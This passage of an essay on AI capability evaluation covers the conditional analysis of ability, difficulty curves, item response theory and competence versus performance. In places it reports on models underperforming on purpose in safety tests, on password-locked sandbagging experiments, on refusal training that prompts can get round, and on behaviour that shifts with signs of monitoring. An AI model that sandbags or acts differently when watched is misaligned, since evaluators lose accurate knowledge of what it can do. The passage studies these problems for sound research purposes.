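| Instruction to output 57 | 57 | 57 | no, because the first change should have made a difference |
| Instruction to output a random number | perhaps 52 | perhaps 59 | no, because the second change should not have made a difference |

Testers can check the rival explanations in the same way. If the model is just repeating the number in the instruction, changing that number to 61 should change the output to 61.

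One relevant change and one irrelevant change aren't enough to rule out luck. If the model is equally likely to give any of the eleven whole numbers from 50 to 60, it gives something other than 57 after the relevant change ten times out of eleven, and gives 57 again after the irrelevant change one time out of eleven. It passes both parts about 8 percent of the time. With three irrelevant changes instead of one, the chance of passing every part falls below 0.1 percent.

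The test also needs a small correction so that every relevant change alters the right answer. Changing "23 + 34" to "24 + 33" is clearly relevant to addition, but the sum is still 57, so a model that adds perfectly would give the same output and fail the uncorrected test.

### The protocol

Harding and Sharadin turn their definition into a procedure with five steps:

1. Decide what counts as doing the task, and write many questions.
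2. Choose several sets of background conditions, and carry out steps 3 and 4 for each.
3. Put every question to the model and record its output.
4. Using a test for trying that was fixed in advance, discard the outputs that are not directed at the task.
5. If there is a set of conditions in which the model reliably succeeds on the remaining questions, conclude that it can do the task. If there is none, conclude that it can't.

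The negative conclusion in step 5 is hard to justify, because the definition covers all possible background conditions and testers can try only a few. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi) points out that evaluations often show that a model can do something but rarely give statistically rigorous evidence that it can't.

To find out what a model can do in a particular product, testers would vary only what the product's users can vary, usually the prompt, and would ask the kinds of questions the product will receive. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) uses the same distinction between a system and its background conditions, and includes limits on computation among the conditions.

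### Attempts and successes

If we count a correct output as a success only when it is directed at the task, the overall success rate has two parts:

success rate = share of questions attempted × success rate among attempts

Harding and Sharadin use this distinction to explain the effects of refusal training, in which developers train a model to decline harmful requests. After this training, a model that used to write hate speech on request may almost always decline. They argue that the training reduces how often the model tries but usually doesn't change how often its attempts succeed. Refusal training changes the model little compared with earlier training, and the usual methods penalise large departures from the original model's outputs. A little more training can undo the refusals, and some prompts get round them.

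They therefore recommend reporting how often a model tries, which is a propensity, as well as what it can do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) notes that more of a capability always improves performance, whereas too much or too little of a propensity can make it worse. This seems true of readiness to try, since a model that attempts everything will help with dangerous requests and one that attempts very little is useless.

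The same distinction applies to two ways of improving a prompt. Testers can include a few worked examples, which help show the model what task to do, or ask it to reason step by step, which makes its attempts more likely to succeed. Suppose that, with a plain prompt, a model attempts half of the questions and gets 60 percent of those right, for an overall success rate of 30 percent. If worked examples raise the share attempted to 90 percent, the overall rate becomes 54 percent. If step-by-step reasoning instead raises the success rate among attempts to 90 percent, the overall rate becomes 45 percent. Real cases are less clear-cut, and Harding and Sharadin accept that worked examples may have other effects too.

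They also think that a fair comparison may need different prompts for different models. Liang and colleagues (2022), who developed the widely used HELM evaluations, gave every model the same prompts and avoided "model-specific incantations". But a prompt that suits one model may lower another's score. Suppose model A scores 70 percent with the first prompt and 60 percent with the second, while model B scores 50 percent with the first and 80 percent with the second. A does better with the first prompt, but B does better, by 80 percent to 70, when each model gets its best prompt. The requirement of trying is meant to exclude prompts that raise the score by giving away the answers.

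Comparisons between models and people raise the same issue. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) mentions studies in which people received instructions and practice trials, but models had to answer without any examples.

Choosing a prompt for each model can be unfair in another way. A company might spend months improving the prompt for its own model and an hour on the prompt for a rival's. Testers should put similar effort into each model's prompt and choose the prompts using questions that don't count toward the final scores.

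### A model that never tries

Suppose refusal training worked perfectly, so that no prompt could get a model to write hate speech. We would probably say the model had lost the ability. But it may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, just as the woman with the aversion would take a red sweet if she tried. Harding and Sharadin doubt that this conditional is definitely true or false, because they mean so little by "trying". If it is true, they suggest borrowing from the act conditional analysis and requiring that the model have a suitable action available.

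One proposal is to measure availability by probability. For a given prompt and set of background conditions, an action's availability is the total probability of all the texts that would count as performing it. For the perfect refuser, the total for writing hate speech is always zero. None of the actions available to it would produce hate speech either, so it is unable to write any.

This gives the result they want, but it threatens their explanation of ordinary refusal training. If a model becomes less able to do something as it becomes less likely to do it, then ordinary refusal training does reduce its abilities. They could reply that ability depends on the highest probability that any prompt can produce. An ordinary refuser would then keep its ability because some unusual prompt makes an attempt likely, but no prompt does this for the perfect refuser.

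It is also unclear which text should count as performing an action such as adding 23 and 34. If only correct answers count, availability is the same as the success rate, and the conditional adds nothing. If some wrong answers count too, we have to know which of them were attempts to add. Kittle made a similar objection to the extra condition in the original act conditional analysis.

*The Master Key Hypothesis* instead calls a capability latent if prompting or steering (altering a network's internal activity while it runs) can bring it out, and absent if the model needs further training to acquire it. The perfect refuser's ability to write hate speech would be latent if steering could bring it out, even though no prompt could. Voudouris and colleagues discuss a system that could work out how to make a dangerous chemical but never does so in any test that would be ethical to run. They suggest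 estimating what it can do from its results on harmless tasks with a similar structure.

Which description is better depends on who wants to know. People who can only send prompts to the perfect refuser can't get hate speech from it, but someone with a copy of the network might get it to write hate speech again with very little training. Harding and Sharadin say that needing very little training to do something is indirect evidence that a model already had the ability. This is hard to reconcile with their verdict that the perfect refuser is unable to write hate speech.

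### What happens to the discarded answers

Step 4 of the protocol can make a model look more capable than it is. Suppose testers give a model 100 sums with two-digit numbers and 100 with ten-digit numbers, and try two prompts.

| Prompt | Attempted | Correct | Correct among attempts | Correct among all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 200 | 100 | 50 percent | 50 percent |
| Question with "Answer only if you are certain" | 80 | 76 | 95 percent | 38 percent |

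With the second prompt, the model replies "I'm not certain" to nearly all of the ten-digit sums. This reply stays the same when the numbers change, so it fails the test for trying and the testers discard it. Step 5 requires only one set of conditions in which the model reliably succeeds when it tries. The second prompt therefore supports the conclusion that the model can do such sums, although it is no better at them than before.

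If a prompt led to no attempts at all, there would be no failed attempts, and on a very literal reading of the definition the model would be able to do anything. Harding and Sharadin clearly don't intend this, and they warn against drawing conclusions about a whole range of questions when the model tries only a narrow part of it. But collecting more data wouldn't solve the problem. With 200,000 sums, the model would still attempt mostly the easy ones, so its success rate among attempts would still be about 95 percent.

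The share that testers discard can be large. In one part of *RefusalBench* (2025), which tests whether models know when to decline a question, GPT-4o declined more than 60 percent of the questions it could have answered from the text provided.

A better approach is to get the model to try the questions it declined, for example with a prompt that insists on an answer. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) uses a similar method for tasks with several steps. To find out how well a model handles a later step, the experimenters supply the correct results of the earlier ones, instead of looking only at cases where the model got them right by itself. Applied to trying, the difference is between two probabilities:

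- P(success | the model tries) is the success rate among the questions that the model happens to attempt.
- P(success | do(the model tries)) is the success rate when the testers make it attempt every question.

In the table, the model gets 95 percent of the questions it attempts right with the cautious prompt. With the plain prompt, it attempts every question and gets 50 percent right. The second figure is closer to what we normally mean by "would succeed if it tried". When testers can't get a model to attempt some of the questions, they should at least report how many it attempted at each level of difficulty.

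### Trying and failing

The test for trying may also discard real failures. Suppose a model tries to work out a ten-digit sum that is too hard for it, and gives a different wrong answer each time the testers reword the question. Its answers vary, so by the test it wasn't trying to add. But a person who worked out a hard sum five times might also get five different answers. Correct answers are more likely to stay the same when the question is reworded, so step 4 will tend to keep a model's successes and discard its failures, especially near the limit of what it can do.

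Consistent mistakes cause a different problem. A model might add correctly except that it never carries from the units to the tens. It answers 52 to "27 + 35" and 53 to "28 + 35", however the testers word the questions. It passes the test, so these answers count as failed attempts to add. But "adding without carrying" predicts its answers better than "adding" does. If the best explanation is the one that predicts best, the model wasn't trying to add in these cases, and the testers should discard them. The model gets 55 percent of two-digit sums right, because 55 of the 100 possible pairs of units digits need no carrying, but it would score 100 percent if the testers discarded the rest.

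It seems more natural to say that the model is trying to add but has a faulty method, as we would say of a child. Harding and Sharadin mention theories on which a behaviour's goal depends on its history. If the model's training rewarded correct sums, then on such a theory its wrong answers could count as attempts to add. But applying the theory would require information about the training as well as the outputs.

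Some failures may be deliberate. A model that worked out each sum and then added one would pass the test and seem to be trying to add and failing. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models can sometimes underperform on purpose when told to. The *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) says that the latest International AI Safety Report cites evidence that some models are starting to do so in safety tests.

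Harding and Sharadin accept that their test can't distinguish between two explanations that predict the same outputs in all conditions. They also accept that for some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the input may be relevant, so testers have no irrelevant changes to try. They suggest that researchers may have to look inside the model.

Yetman argues for this with the example of Maha, who is driving home when her partner asks her to collect their children from school. She has never driven to the school from where she is. If she arrives home with the children, she may have used a map, or she may have reached the school by taking every right turn. If she arrives without them, she may have had a perfect map but found the roads closed. We can't tell from her success or failure whether she had a map.

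Looking inside a model can be misleading too. Researchers often use a probe, a small network trained to detect some feature of the input from a larger network's internal activity. According to Yetman, Levinstein and Herrmann used probes that could distinguish true statements from false ones, but accuracy fell sharply, in some cases to below chance, when they tested the probes on negated versions of the statements. The probes had apparently learned to detect something that only correlated with truth in the original examples, much as BERT had relied on shared words.

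Researchers can get stronger evidence by changing the internal activity and seeing how the output changes. Suppose the model that deliberately adds one to the correct sum answers 63 to "27 + 35". If researchers found activity inside it that seemed to stand for 62, and changing that activity to stand for 70 made the model answer 71, they would have good reason to think it can add.

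## Capabilities as dispositions measured against difficulty

We can find out how fragile a kind of glass is without understanding its inner structure, by hitting samples harder and harder until they break. Voudouris and colleagues regard an AI system's capabilities as dispositions and want to measure them in much the same way, by making a task gradually harder and recording how often the system still succeeds.

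### Demands and incentives

What a system does depends partly on the system and partly on its situation. Voudouris and colleagues express this as a probability:

p(v | π, θ)

- v is the behaviour we are interested in, such as giving the right answer to a sum.
- π stands for the features of the situation that affect whether the behaviour occurs, such as the number of digits in the sum.
- θ stands for the features of the system that affect it. Testers can't observe these directly, so they have to infer them from the results.
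- The vertical bar means "given", so the whole expression is the probability of the behaviour given that situation and that system.

Some features of a situation make a behaviour harder, and others make it more attractive. Suppose someone asks a system to break into a computer network. The system may be less likely to do it if it has to combine five security flaws instead of one, and more likely if the user says the owner has agreed. The number of flaws is a demand, and the owner's supposed agreement is an incentive. A capability is a disposition that appears more or less often as the demands change, while a propensity is one that varies with the incentives.

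Voudouris and colleagues accept three claims that philosophers commonly make about dispositions. The first is that a disposition has a causal basis, meaning that features of the system and the situation together cause the behaviour. Testers need evidence that this causal link exists, but they don't need to know how it works, so they can measure a capability without looking inside the network. The second is that dispositions come in degrees. The third is that we can compare two systems that have never taken the same test, just as we can compare glasses that broke in different laboratories if both laboratories measured force in the same units.

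### Designs for arithmetic and honesty

Their method has four steps:

1. Decide which system to measure, for example the trained network or the whole product.
2. Propose which features of the situation make a difference to the behaviour.
3. Define a way of measuring those features before the test, without using the system's own results.
4. Vary the features, repeat each test several times, and record how the probability of the behaviour changes.

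They illustrate the method with two designs, neither of which they carried out. For arithmetic, testers would vary the number of steps in a problem, the number of digits and the amount of carrying. If they varied only the digits, the results might look like this invented example:

| Digits in each number | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (percent) | 99 | 95 | 70 | 20 | 2 |

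The measurement is either the whole pattern or a summary of it. One such summary is the largest tested number of digits at which the system is right at least 90 percent of the time, which is four in the example.

The other design is for what they call a propensity for honesty, although they would record whether the system gives advice it is supposed to withhold. Testers would vary how well the user justifies the request, how urgent or vulnerable the user seems, and whether there are signs that someone is monitoring the conversation. These features affect only how inclined the system is to give the advice, not whether it knows the advice.

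### A curve instead of a verdict

On Harding and Sharadin's conditional account, a model can do something if it reliably succeeds when it tries, under some set of background conditions. Once we have decided how reliable it must be, the model either has the capability or doesn't. We learn more from a curve of success rate against difficulty, because we can apply any standard of reliability to it and see where the failures begin.

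Measuring success against difficulty also avoids a problem with their protocol, in which a model can look good at addition because the testers discard the long sums it declines. If they plot short and long sums separately, they will see either a very low success rate for the long ones or no data.

But without the condition about trying, a low success rate could reflect either refusal or inability. A model that refuses nearly every request for a phishing email will have a low success rate at every level of difficulty, and so will a model that can't write one. Testers can try to distinguish them by varying the incentives as well as the difficulty. If a model succeeds much more often at the same level of difficulty when the user gives a good reason, at least some of its earlier failures were probably refusals.

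Measuring a capability against difficulty works only if testers can change a task's demands without changing the incentives. Voudouris and colleagues call capabilities and propensities conceptually independent, but one feature of a task may affect both. Asking a model for an attack that combines five security flaws makes the task harder, and may also make the request look more dangerous, so that the model refuses more often. The resulting curve would then reflect both the model's capability and its propensity to refuse.

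A curve doesn't exclude memorisation either, so testers would still need to use sums that the model can't have seen.

### Tea at 62.5 percent

Most tests of AI systems report an average score instead of a curve. Voudouris and colleagues imagine a model that gets 62.5 percent on MATH, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) with 12,500 competition problems. People would normally treat that score as a measure of the model's mathematical capability.

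They explain what is wrong with this by imagining an attempt to measure the temperature of a cup of tea without any theory of heat. We gather some glass tubes of unknown liquids, each with one mark on it, a piece of chocolate, your hand and mine. We dip each in the tea and note whether the liquid passes the mark, the chocolate melts or the hand flinches. Five of the eight respond, so we announce that the tea has a temperature of 62.5 percent. Hotter tea would get a higher score, but the score depends on which objects we happened to use, and we can't use it to predict how a new object would respond.

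The invented sums show the same problem. That system would average about 57 percent on a test with equal numbers of sums of each length. If 80 percent of the sums had two digits and the other lengths made up 5 percent each, it would average about 89 percent, although it would be no better at arithmetic.

Many benchmarks also have a vague target. Voudouris and colleagues cite a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, which found that nearly half were meant to measure something whose definition was disputed or missing. More than a quarter used questions that were simply convenient to collect.

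The tea example shows that an average isn't a measure of capability in their sense, but averages can still be useful. If a company's customers will send a model the same mixture of questions as the test, the average score is a good estimate of the share it will get right, but it becomes misleading when the mixture changes.

### Difficulty inferred from who failed

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for testing people, takes account of the fact that some questions are harder than others. Its simplest version is the Rasch model, named after Georg Rasch. If θ is a system's ability and b is the difficulty of a question, then:

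probability of a correct answer = exp(θ − b) ÷ (1 + exp(θ − b))

Suppose a system has an ability of 1, and we give it two questions with difficulties of 0 and 3. On the easier question, θ − b is 1, so the probability of a correct answer is 2.72 ÷ 3.72, or about 73 percent. On the harder one, θ − b is −2, so the probability is 0.135 ÷ 1.135, or about 12 percent. When ability and difficulty are equal, the probability is 50 percent.

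Researchers who test AI systems usually estimate the abilities and difficulties in the formula together, from a table of which systems answered which questions correctly. Voudouris and colleagues object that this makes the explanation circular, because a question counts as difficult when many systems fail it, and its difficulty is then used to explain why they failed. Researchers can't learn from these estimates what makes a question difficult or how to write another that is equally hard, and two questions with the same difficulty may require completely different skills.

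They also object that the results depend on which other systems took the test, whereas a system's capability doesn't. A defender of the Rasch model can partly answer this. In the example, the odds of success on the easier question are about 20 times the odds on the harder one. For a stronger system with an ability of 4, the probabilities rise to about 98 and 73 percent, but the odds still differ by a factor of about 20. So if the model is right, adding stronger systems doesn't change how the two questions compare.

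But this answer assumes that all systems find the same questions hard. Suppose eight models get a question about fractions right and a question about addition wrong, while two do the opposite. The addition question then counts as harder. If the testers had used two models of the first kind and eight of the second, the same fractions question would have counted as harder.

Voudouris and colleagues don't object to item response theory itself. In working memory research, for example, psychologists ask people to remember a list while dealing with distracting items. Their theory predicts that the task is harder when the distractors are the list's own items in a different order. Because the theory identifies in advance what makes the task difficult, the statistical model can measure something that doesn't depend on who failed.

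### Every score relies on a theory

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that anyone who treats a score as evidence of capability is already relying on a theory of what capability is. They compare several theories from the testing of people:

- On the simplest, each result is a true score plus random error, and the errors average out to zero. Capability is then the average score over the questions.
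- Item response theory treats capability as a hidden trait that makes correct answers more likely, especially on easier questions.
- A third theory treats capability as a set of skills, each of which the system either has or lacks. A system with all the skills that a question requires may still slip, and a system without them may guess correctly.

The question "What is 3 + 4 − 1?" requires addition and subtraction. The theory allows for a slip by a system that has both skills, like the golfer's missed putt, and for a correct guess by a system that lacks either skill, like the beginner's lucky throw. Suppose the chance of a slip is 10 percent and the chance of a lucky guess is 5 percent. If we start by thinking it equally likely that a system has both skills or doesn't, one correct answer should raise our confidence that it has them to about 95 percent, and one wrong answer should lower it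 to about 10 percent.

The choice of theory affects what we conclude from the same answers. When Jo and Wilson used the theory of separate skills, they counted poor results on recommending films as evidence of weak social reasoning. Their estimates of social reasoning rose markedly when they used a related theory that also included general knowledge, because a lack of that knowledge explained much of the failure.

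They also tested how much a question's wording affects scores. They gave seven small open-source models eight tasks, such as saying which of two words is longer or whether a sentence is sarcastic, with each question in its original wording and 20 others. Average scores on the original wording differed from those on the reworded questions by up to 15 percentage points, in either direction. For a single question, a model's success rate with a given wording typically differed from its average by 10 to 50 points. On questions about what caused an event, two smaller models beat larger ones from the same family with the original wording, but the larger ones had higher averages across many wordings.

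The shifts were generally smaller for two stronger models, GPT-4.1 and its "mini" version, at roughly 0 to 8 points for film recommendations and somewhat more for graduate-level science questions. Those models are now old too, so the exact figures may not apply to current systems. But the experiment shows that errors due to wording don't necessarily cancel out, although the simplest theory assumes they do. If the same people write every question in the same style, that style may favour one model throughout.

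Jo and Wilson conclude that no theory is strictly better than the others, and recommend that testers state which one they are using and check whether another would change the result. Voudouris and colleagues are less tolerant, and deny that an average measures a capability at all. The disagreement is partly about words, since an average does measure expected success on a fixed mixture of questions. But some theories will predict better than others how a system will do on questions unlike those in the test, and we can find out which.

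### Difficulty levels set before the test

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, tried to do this. They wrote 18 scales for the demands a question makes, including logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and how unusual the question is. Each scale runs from 0 to 5 or more, with a written description and examples for each level. GPT-4o used the scales to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Its ratings agreed well with those that five people reached after discussion, although all five had co-written the paper.

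A system's ability on a scale is the level at which it gets half the questions right, provided that the other demands are no higher. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and got 62 percent of the relevant questions right. If the testers had repeated the hardest of those questions 500 times, its score would have fallen below 40 percent, but its ability would still have been 4.3. The calculation uses only that model's results, so it doesn't depend on which other models took the test.

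The scales can also explain scores that seem to conflict. A small DeepSeek model scored 90.5 percent on one benchmark and only 13.3 percent on another, though both are supposed to test mathematical reasoning. The model's ability was between 4.2 and 4.5 on each of three reasoning scales. Typical questions on the first benchmark have levels of 2, 1 and 0 on those scales, while those on the second have levels of around 4 or 5.

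To test whether the demands predict success, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical program for each of 15 models to estimate the model's chance of answering a given question correctly. Given one question the model got right and one it got wrong, the programs gave the first a higher chance about 84 percent of the time on new questions of familiar kinds, 81 percent on new tasks and 75 percent on new benchmarks. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

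These are good results, particularly for new benchmarks, where the rival methods got much worse. But a language model trained to predict success from the text of the question did about as well on familiar kinds of question, and reached 79 percent on new tasks. So the main advantages of the scales are that people can understand their predictions and that the predictions stay more accurate on unfamiliar material.

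### Adding propensities

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* extends this approach to propensities. In one of its examples, a system has to choose the pot with more money in it, but it has a preference for red. If the red pot contains $100 and the blue pot $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot contains $200, the system can have a stronger preference and still choose correctly. Each question therefore has a range of propensities that allow success, from a lower limit l to an upper limit u. Apart from some adjustments, the formula is:

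probability of success = σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

Here θ is the system's propensity, a controls how sharply success falls off near the limits, and σ(x) means 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−x)). If there is no upper limit, the second factor is 1. If a is also 1, the expression reduces to the Rasch formula with l as the difficulty, so *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* can treat capability as a special case.

In the experiments, instructions pushed 12 models towards or away from four tendencies, such as avoiding risk and answering questions beyond their knowledge. The measured propensities mostly followed the instructions, but one model's measured introversion hardly followed them. Adding propensities to the 18 demands improved predictions on unseen benchmarks by a modest 1.9 percentage points on the measure Zhou and colleagues used, but did not significantly improve predictions on familiar benchmarks.

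This evidence supports only part of Voudouris and colleagues' view. The experiments changed the systems' instructions and measured task success, whereas Voudouris and colleagues' design for testing honesty keeps the system fixed and varies the incentives. If an instruction can turn a cautious model into a reckless one, the propensity belongs to the network together with its instructions.

The ratings may also be less exact than the formulas suggest. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) used one language model to write questions, each intended to have a particular range, and another to rate them. The second model's rating matched the intended range exactly for only 30.5 percent of the questions, although both limits were within one level of the intended ones for 83.2 percent.

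### Difficult for whom

The scales that Zhou and colleagues use rely on what people fail at to define difficulty, not on what AI systems fail at. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 100 can answer a question at level 3, and one in 10,000 at level 5. This avoids the circularity, but a question that is hard for people may not be hard for a model.

There is evidence that the questions that are hard for people often differ from those that are hard for models. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026) compared children with models that process both images and text, and found that within a task, the correlations between question difficulty for children and for models were mostly positive but small. The children did relatively better at addition and worse at fractions than the models. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that questions people find difficult are often trivial for language models,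 and that models agree with each other about difficulty much more than with people.

Zhou and colleagues can reply that their scales predict where models fail, and that success generally falls as the demands rise. The reply is strong, but the second point is better evidence that the levels measure something like difficulty for those models. Their program fits a separate pattern to each model, so it could predict well even if a model succeeded more often at some higher levels than at lower ones.

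Testers could measure difficulty without relying on people by counting features of the task, such as digits or steps. Another option is perplexity, one of the difficulty measures in *Four Quadrants of Difficulty* (2026). Perplexity is higher when a language model assigns a text a lower probability, and testers can calculate it before the model attempts the task. But neither kind of measure is guaranteed to match what is hard for the model. The number of digits is a poor measure of difficulty for the model that never carries from the units to the tens, because that model gets 27 + 35 wrong but can add two ten-digit numbers if their units digits need no carrying.

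Jo and Wilson leave open what it would mean for a problem to be intrinsically difficult for an AI system. Perhaps it is enough to treat difficulty as we treat the force that breaks glass. We can define a unit of force without mentioning breakage, but we had to break things to learn that force breaks them. Similarly, testers can count the digits or carries in a sum without knowing how any model performs, but only a model's failures can show that either makes sums difficult for it. This isn't circular if the testers choose the measure first and then check whether it predicts the model's failures on new sums.

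Measuring difficulty on more than one scale limits how far we can compare systems. Suppose one model handles long sums but makes mistakes whenever it has to carry, while another carries correctly but fails at anything over six digits. Each has a definite capability on each scale, but there may be no answer to which is better at addition unless we decide how much length and carrying matter to us.

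## When a system fails at what it is able to do

A curve of success against difficulty shows where a system begins to fail, but not why. One missed putt proves little about a golfer's ability. Even a thousand wrong answers may not show that a model can't add, if they all have the same cause, unrelated to addition.

### Infants, chimpanzees and image networks

Psychologists who study infants and animals have long dealt with this problem. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), Firestone argued that anyone who compares machines with people should borrow these psychologists' methods. Babies, for example, apparently know that unsupported things fall. When researchers put on puppet shows for them, they stared longer at objects that floated in mid-air than at objects resting on a surface. Babies still drop their favourite toys, without seeming to expect them to fall,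 because they have poor control of their hands. Someone who saw only the dropped toys might conclude that babies know nothing about gravity.

A fairer test can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees who grow up among English speakers never learn to speak, but that may only be because they have the wrong vocal tract. So researchers placed a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky with a human family and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which is much better evidence that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language than their failure to speak.

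Firestone gives three ways to make comparisons with machines fairer, each with an example from image recognition:

- Testers can give the machine human limits. Changes too small for people to see can make a network mistake a cat for a dog. When researchers passed the pictures through a model of the human eye first, they could fool the networks only with changes that made the cat look like a dog to people too.
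- They can give people the machine's limits. Networks labelled some meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle", but they had to pick from a fixed list of labels. People who also had to pick from a list agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict.
- They can give each a version of the task that suits it. People recognise a cropped picture until the crop reaches a certain size, and then suddenly fail, while networks seemed to get worse gradually. But the researchers had chosen the crops to suit people. With crops chosen for the networks, the networks failed suddenly too.

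These networks are now old, and most of the examples are about whether machines see as people do, but the reasoning also applies to ability. If a failure disappears when testers remove a limit that has nothing to do with the task, the failure wasn't evidence of inability.

### Three sources of misleading failure

Linguists have often used the distinction between competence and performance against language models. Many assume that the models capture only patterns of usage and not the competence behind them, as Millière (2024) notes in *Language Models as Models of Language*. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) complain that researchers apply the distinction to models in only one direction. Researchers warn that a model may score well without the competence, but rarely that it may score badly despite having it. Millière and Rathkopf describe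 three things that can make a competent model fail.

One reason a system can fail at something it is able to do is the format of the test. To find out whether a model knows English grammar, testers can show it "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask which is better. They can also measure which sentence the model assigns a higher probability. A model may fail the first test and pass the second, because the first also requires it to answer a question about grammar.

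Testing people and models differently can also distort comparisons between them, since people often get practice that models don't. People who had practised did better than models at matching verbs to distant subjects in complicated sentences, but when Lampinen (2023) put a few examples in the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better.

A system can also fail because it does too little computation. A model that must answer immediately can do only limited processing, and theorists have proved that this is not enough for many problems that require a series of steps. Millière and Rathkopf mention an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing before it answers. It had to supply the missing noun in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and then needed larger jars because the ___ "were too big". After a few repetitions it favoured "jars", but after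 more it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks".

Finally, one process in a network can interfere with another. Researchers trained a small network on clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 makes 2 on a twelve-hour clock. It developed a general method for these sums, but answers it had memorised earlier kept spoiling its results on new sums until further training removed the memorised answers.

Millière and Rathkopf count a demand as separate from the ability in question if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of that ability. The same failure can therefore be misleading about one ability and informative about another. Language models used to be notorious for miscounting the letter "r" in "strawberry". Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, explain that a model may receive the word as three tokens, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", and so has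 no direct access to the letters, which they compare to a problem with eyesight. The mistake is poor evidence that a model can't count, but good evidence that it can't reliably count the letters in a word, which may be all the user wanted to know.

### The same knowledge in two formats

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested whether a demanding format harms weaker models more than stronger ones. They gave four kinds of task, each in two formats, to 13 open base models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights.

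| Task | More demanding format | Less demanding format |
|---|---|---|
| Continue a pattern of digits | write the digits | give the right option the highest probability |
| Solve a puzzle with a tempting wrong answer | write the answer | give the right answer a higher probability than the tempting one |
| Predict the last word of a passage | answer a question about which word comes next | give the word a high probability as the passage continues |
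| Recognise the grammatical sentence | say which of two sentences is better | give the grammatical one a higher probability |

In one of the puzzles, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, though $3 is the tempting answer.

The models generally did better in the less demanding format, and the gap was smaller for larger models. This pattern was statistically significant for every task except the puzzles, though the Pythia family of models mostly didn't follow it. Hu and Frank also tested one model on the digit patterns and the last words at ten points during its training. In both tasks, the model started doing well earlier in the less demanding format.

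Guessing explains part of this result. A model without the relevant knowledge will choose the right one of four options about 25 percent of the time, but it will almost never write the right answer when given no options. It would therefore show a large gap between the formats without any hidden knowledge, and the gap could shrink as models improved. The grammar task is better evidence because guessing scores 50 percent in both formats. The last-word prediction task also avoids the problem because Hu and Frank compared the probability of the same word in both formats.

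These models are small by current standards. If the pattern continues, the format of a simple question should matter less for today's strongest models. But people now give those models much longer tasks, so limits on time and tools may matter more.

### Small blue circles

A capability can also be present when no ordinary prompt brings it out. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024), Park, Okawa and colleagues trained small image generators on pictures of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles. They then asked for small blue circles, which were not in the training pictures. In some of their five runs, ordinary instructions worked after about 8,000 training steps, while in others they never worked reliably. But when the researchers strengthened the part of the network's internal activity that stood for "blue", all five runs produced small blue circles from about 6,000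 steps. An instruction with an exaggerated value for blue had the same effect.

The researchers' interventions didn't work before about 6,000 steps, so they depended on something the network had learned by then and weren't simply adding the blue. Park and colleagues also took the component that processes instructions from the end of a successful run and put it into earlier versions of the network. Those versions began to succeed at roughly the same point in training. Later training therefore seems to have taught the network mainly to connect the instruction with something it could already draw.

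Park and colleagues found a more extreme case with photographs of faces. The generator never learned to produce women in hats from ordinary instructions, even after 2 million steps, but internal interventions began to produce them at around 500,000. The researchers suggest that generative models in general have such hidden capabilities, but this is a broad conclusion to draw from simple shapes and one set of photographs.

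Experiments on language models now provide similar evidence. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes tests on eleven "password-locked" models, which perform well only if the prompt contains a password. An earlier comparison, *The Elicitation Game* (2025), found that prompts and further training could unlock such models but that altering their internal activity could not. On multiple-choice reasoning questions, the 2026 paper's new method of altering that activity worked as well as further training. Adjustments based on one set of questions also worked on another set, so the adjustments can't just have supplied the answers.

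We can be confident the ability was there in these experiments because the researchers had locked it themselves. But an artificial lock may be easier to open than whatever prevents an ordinary model from using an ability. If a system underperforms on purpose, ordinary tests give only a lower bound on what it can do.

### Revealing an ability or teaching it

If testers may change anything, they can turn almost any failure into a success, for example by training the model until it succeeds. It is hard to say which changes reveal an ability and which create one, because each of the usual changes can do either.

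| Change | It reveals an ability if | It supplies something new if |
|---|---|---|
| Better prompt | it makes the task clear | it contains the answer or the method |
| Worked examples | they show what kind of answer to give | they teach the rules of a code invented for the test |
| More computing time | the model needs longer to apply a method it has | the model uses the time to learn a method from material it has looked up |
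| Tools | the tool handles a separate part of the task | the tool does the part that the test is about |
| Light further training | results also improve on very different questions | the model only repeats what the training contained |

More computing time seems the least suspicious of these changes. Millière and Rathkopf compare it to giving pen and paper to a student who can't solve a problem in her head. But she still can't solve it without them, which may matter if she has to answer at once. She has one ability and lacks another, just as Julian could walk to the car but not up a steep hill.

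Cases involving tools are harder to assess. Webb and colleagues (2023) found that language models could solve puzzles such as "ABC is to ABE as MNO is to what?" Lewis and Mitchell (2024) reordered the alphabet, and the models did worse, which suggested that they had no general ability to find analogies. Webb and colleagues replied that the new puzzles also require counting positions in the alphabet, which those models did badly without a tool such as a program they could run. Success with a program is evidence that the model can find analogies if the program only counts and the model still has to find the rule, but not if the program also finds the rule.

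For further training, one proposed criterion is how little of it the model needs. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, offer a way to measure this. If a model gives the right answer a probability p, its surprise at that answer is −log₂ p bits. A probability of 1/2 means one bit of surprise, and a probability of 1/8 means three. Then:

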